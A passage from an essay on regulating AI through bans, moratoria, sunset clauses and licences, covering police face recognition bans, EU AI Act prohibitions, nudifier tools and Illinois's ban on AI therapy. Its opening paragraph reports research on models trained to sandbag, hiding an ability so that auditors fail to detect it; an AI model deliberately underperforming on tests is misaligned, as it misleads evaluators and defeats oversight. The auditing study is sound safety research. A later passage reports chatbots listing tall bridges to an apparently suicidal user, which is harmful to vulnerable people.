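Both sides could learn from experiments in which researchers train a model to hide an ability and then check whether auditors find it. Jordan Taylor and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), and the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. Training the models on correct answers usually revealed the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, which caused false alarms. If auditors learned to find hidden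 abilities consistently, even in models that recognise when they are being tested, a model's failure on a test would be much better evidence that it lacks the ability. If auditors kept failing as models improved, people who favour assurance would have good reason to support a pause.

Supporters of the 2025 statement would want such evidence to persuade most scientists, but the statement doesn't specify how large a majority counts as consensus. Barrett and colleagues would also want evidence about how the company works, and Feakins and colleagues would want a record of hazards and precautions from before training began. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap closed and AI began to change organisations within months, their case for relying on slow adoption would weaken.

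Sanders and Casar's pause could end once a regulator had rules it trusted. Their permanent ban has no such condition, so a superintelligence conclusively proven safe would still be illegal unless Congress changed the law.

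## Whether bans hold and what they cost

A law against an AI use achieves little if people can rename the use, get the same result another way, or break the rule unnoticed. Legislators also have to keep the ban in force when a shocking crime or a promising product creates pressure for an exception. Certification involves the same four tasks in other forms:

| Task | With a ban | With a certificate |
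|---|---|---|
| Define the use | The wording has to cover the harmful use and spare harmless ones | The assessed use has to match what customers do |
| Close off substitutes | People may turn to a neighbouring police force, a private supplier or a foreign website | The maker may pick a lenient assessor or claim an exemption |
| Detect breaches | Inspectors look for something people are hiding | Assessors look for faults in a system that the maker shows them |
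| Withstand pressure | Officials ask for exceptions | Makers ask for easier requirements and later deadlines |

Inspectors enforcing a ban often don't need to measure a system's error rate, because finding it in use is enough to prove a violation. But people who break a ban will hide what they are doing, whereas a maker who wants a certificate has to show the certifier at least some of its files.

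### Police face recognition in American cities

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within months, and Boston, New Orleans and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020. Many supporters feared what a state could do with accurate face recognition, as well as the consequences of misidentification.

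The definition in San Francisco's ordinance covered iPhones the city had already bought for its employees, because the phones unlock by recognising a face. That December the city amended the ordinance to allow the phones, as long as nobody used the feature.

A bigger problem was that police could get searches from forces in other towns, which their city's ban didn't bind. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. The department said these requests broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty.

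Those numbers are small, however. New York City, which has no ban, has about ten times as many residents as San Francisco, and its police reported 9,850 face recognition requests in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have made about 1,000 a year. Unless most of their searches remain hidden, the ban prevented nearly all the searches they would otherwise have made.

The same figures suggest what police may lose under a ban. New York's police said their face recognition requests led to 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murder cases. A possible match is only a lead, and detectives would have solved some of those cases without it. In *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities and linked the technology to lower rates of serious violence. But police forces that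 buy face recognition may adopt other new methods at the same time, so the study is weak evidence of how many crimes a ban allows.

Some bans on police use of face recognition didn't last. In 2021 Virginia stopped local police from using it without the legislature's approval, and a year later the legislature approved a list of uses. New Orleans relaxed its ban in July 2022 to allow searches in violent crime cases. From 2023 a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran live face recognition on its own cameras and sent alerts to police officers' phones, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post reported on them.

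Most American cities never passed a ban, and city bans don't bind federal officers. Immigration agents photograph people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. They had used it more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026. The British government announced the same month that it would increase the number of police vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50.

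### Exceptions to the EU's ban on live face recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from identifying people in public spaces by their faces or other physical traits in real time. It allows three exceptions, if the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
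- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can run such searches only if the member state has passed a law allowing them, and a state may choose to allow just some of them or none. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the request is refused.

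Each exception is narrow, but a city that wants to use even one of them needs cameras and matching software ready. General surveillance requires mostly the same equipment, so only the approval procedure would prevent it. People who trust their courts may accept that, but anyone who accepts Hartzog and Selinger's prediction that limits will erode has good reason to object.

The ban also allows close substitutes. Police may search recorded footage under the high-risk rules, and data protection law is the main limit on shops that scan their customers. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, since attending a march isn't on the list of serious crimes. The police system compares still images with a database, so whether its use breaks Article 5 depends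 partly on how quickly a system must make that comparison to count as live.

### Enforcement of Article 5

In early 2026, a year after the first prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. A bill in Ireland, for example, would split the prohibitions among several bodies, including the central bank and the workplace, media and data protection regulators.

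Sources disagree about when enforcement became possible. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, when the Act's rules on fines began to apply. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of the enforcement rules, and notes that countries were still choosing their authorities in May. Companies therefore had to obey the prohibitions for a year and a half while few officials could enforce them.

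The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of whether the bans work, since companies may have withdrawn prohibited products or kept selling them unobserved. Enforcement under older laws shows some of the difficulties ahead. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from billions of online photographs, but the company disputes their jurisdiction.

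The European Commission would consider adding a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act only if a practice violates EU values or rights, the existing list doesn't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing laws probably covered the risk. Most countries it consulted saw no need for a new ban and wanted more experience first, but the EU enacted one two months after the Commission's report.

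### Tools that make sexual images without consent

In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including children. The amendment that followed prohibits AI systems made to generate such images, as well as general systems without adequate safeguards against it.

The objection to a purpose-built "nudifier" is categorical, because a better tool makes more convincing fakes and so does more harm. The objection rests on the lack of consent. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may still offer a tool for making intimate images of adults if it can reliably collect and demonstrate each depicted person's explicit consent. The rule for general image generators is closer to assurance.

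The legislators also had to separate abuse from ordinary uses. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture. Doctors may also use such systems to diagnose or treat a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

AlgorithmWatch and eight other groups accept that the harm is severe but think the wording may still be too broad. They fear that companies will block sex workers' lawful material and sexual health information to avoid trouble, and that a provider could be liable if someone gets around its safeguards. The law partly addresses the concern about liability by requiring "reasonable and adequate" measures instead of perfect ones. It gives less protection against overblocking, which carries no fine under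 this ban, while a provider that blocks too little risks a large one.

The groups also object to how legislators chose what to prohibit. Police and migration authorities can still use emotion recognition, which the Act forbids in workplaces and schools, and EU companies can export systems they may not sell at home. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland warned that new prohibitions could delay the amendment and make the law less predictable, while Ireland supported the new ban.

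Finding the people who run these tools may be harder than defining the tools. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, but only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two had pages that showed their biography or portrait with a link to a tool for making such images. Other results included old search entries whose content may have disappeared or never existed.

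The search took place before the ban applied, so it can't show whether the ban works, but repeating it in a year would help show that. Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them outside the EU. They want the ban to cover the linking pages and misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, and they want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. Cutting off payments could affect operators that European inspectors can't visit.

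Fines may have less effect on such an operator. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A site with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore risk at most €35,000 under the Act, although its owner might also face criminal charges under other laws. Some countries may not be ready to impose even that fine. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

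### State laws against AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and they must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each breach. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Utah instead required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricted how companies use the conversations.

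Supporters of the Illinois law mostly said that chatbots were unqualified and could hurt people, which is an argument from missing evidence. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues sent chatbots a message from someone who had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots listed bridges. But the law has no test that a better chatbot could pass, so, like the proposed permanent ban on superintelligence, it would still apply after the problem that prompted it was gone, unless legislators changed it.

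People also object to AI therapy on principle. Therapists were among the workers many Americans didn't want AI to replace even if it did the job better, and some people think being understood by another person is part of the treatment. That is a good reason to make human therapy available, but a weaker reason to stop an adult who knows she is talking to software and prefers it to a six-month wait.

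The best evidence on the other side is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), in which Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. After eight weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, more than in the group waiting for access. But the study compared Therabot only with waiting, and staff monitored the conversations, so it doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist or is safe without supervision.

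For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is waiting for care. About half of American adults with a mental illness receive no treatment in a given year, and more than 120 million Americans live in areas with a federally designated shortage of mental health professionals. A ban protects people who would otherwise swap a good therapist for a bad chatbot, but it may harm someone in a rural county who has no therapist and could have used a fairly good chatbot.

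Many such people will probably use a general chatbot instead. The Illinois law covers services that diagnose or treat, and exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that one therapy app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois, while another, Earkick, had stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and called it a "chatbot for self care". The new label is more accurate if the product can't provide therapy, but changing the label doesn't make the chatbot's answers safer.

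### Why organisations abandon systems

Laws account for only some of the AI systems that are abandoned. Nari Johnson and colleagues studied 40 abandoned algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) and found that campaigns against them followed a common pattern. People discover a harm, work out its cause and publicise it. The organisation then discusses the complaint, decides what to do and shuts the system down, sometimes after repeating earlier steps. All 40 cases were public and involved harm or a fear of it, so the study excludes projects that companies dropped quietly.

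In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) sorted the reasons for abandoning an AI system into six groups: ethical concerns, pressure or advice from people affected, technical problems in development, the organisation's own priorities, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI controversies and surveyed practitioners about their own projects.

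Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database but only 3 of the 17 in the survey. Technical problems contributed to 14 of the survey cases, resources and organisational priorities to 9 each, and legal worries to one. The difference is partly due to the method, since a database of controversies contains few projects abandoned because of poor data. The survey is also tiny, and five of its 17 cases are systems that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped.

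Still, the survey suggests that asking what a bad project will cost to maintain may do more to stop it than arguing about principles. Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca amid criticism that the model spread misinformation, but cited running costs in its public statement. Amsterdam likewise ended Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, when an earlier objection on principle had failed to stop the project.

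Systems that stop for practical reasons can return when circumstances change. Several respondents said their organisations might restart a project if they had more staff or time. Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent abandonments because the systems had come back. Uber suspended its driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed in Pittsburgh, and Malta revived a video surveillance programme years after stopping it. A legal ban is harder to reverse quietly, which is an advantage if the use is wrong and a drawback if the technology improves.

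### Doubts about prohibiting high-stakes uses

Companies can also ban uses through the terms on which they sell a model. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 precautions, including a company policy against high-stakes applications, backed by checks on customers' identity. That policy wasn't among the eight measures the study prioritized, which included incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release. Another of the eight was a limit, set by a third party, on a model's risk or abilities that would halt development or deployment if exceeded. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought such a limit would work, depending on the type of risk.

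The experts were told to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, so the survey can't show how well a ban would hold if it were poorly enforced. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry.

The most obvious doubt about such bans is that a customer can evade them by lying about the purpose or downloading a model that nobody supervises. Supporters can reply that a ban needn't stop everyone to be useful, as San Francisco's five known searches suggest. That argument is stronger for police departments, which have budgets and records, than for an anonymous website.

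Critics also complain that "high-stakes" is vague. A nurse who asks a chatbot to explain a drug's side effects is using it for a serious matter, but few people would want to stop her. Legislators can list particular purposes instead, as the AI Act does, but they must update the list as new uses appear.

A ban can also push users towards products that get less scrutiny. Suppose 10,000 people use a tested therapy chatbot that seriously harms one user in 1,000, or 10 people. After a ban, 7,000 give up chatbots and 3,000 switch to an untested one that seriously harms one in 100. The number harmed rises to 30. If the untested chatbot were as safe as the old one, the number would fall to three. Regulators therefore need to know what users will do instead, and can reduce the harm by also acting against the worst substitutes.

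The last doubt is that a ban can prevent the studies that would measure the benefits lost to it. Illinois could exempt supervised trials without letting companies sell chatbots to the public. People who object categorically to a use, such as nudifiers, would see no point in trials of it, because they object to the tool doing what it is designed to do.

### Moratoria, sunset clauses and licences

A moratorium suspends a use temporarily. It suits a presumptive objection if it includes a test for lifting it, so that developers know what they have to prove. In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling face recognition to American police for a year, hoping that Congress would regulate it. Amazon then extended the pause indefinitely, but set no test that the technology could pass to end it.

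A rigorous test for ending a moratorium can be expensive. Suppose regulators would allow a therapy chatbot only after a trial that could detect a rise in suicidal crises from 2% of participants to 3%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level would require about 7,600 people in two equal groups, roughly 36 times as many as in Therabot's trial. A start-up might not be able to pay for this, so the state may have to fund the trial to keep the moratorium from lasting as long as a ban.

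A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. California prohibited face recognition in police body cameras from January 2020, but the ban lapsed three years later because efforts to extend it failed. The clause meant that supporters had to win a second vote to keep the ban. If the clause is attached to a permission instead, the people who want to keep using the system have to show legislators its results. That version fits the presumptive position better, provided legislators don't renew the permission out of habit.

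A licence allows a specific use and forbids the rest. When Virginia replaced its ban on police facial recognition in 2022, it limited police to a list of purposes and to software that had identified the right person at least 98% of the time in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Under the law, a match alone can't justify an arrest. These rules combine limits on purpose with a performance test, which a certificate alone would not do.

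The 98% figure measures only how often the software finds someone whose photograph is in the file. If the person on camera isn't in the file, the software may return an innocent lookalike. Police photographs can also be worse than those in the tests. Limiting the purpose of searches works only if someone outside the department regularly checks the search log, since an officer allowed to search for a kidnapper can use the same software to search for an ex-wife.
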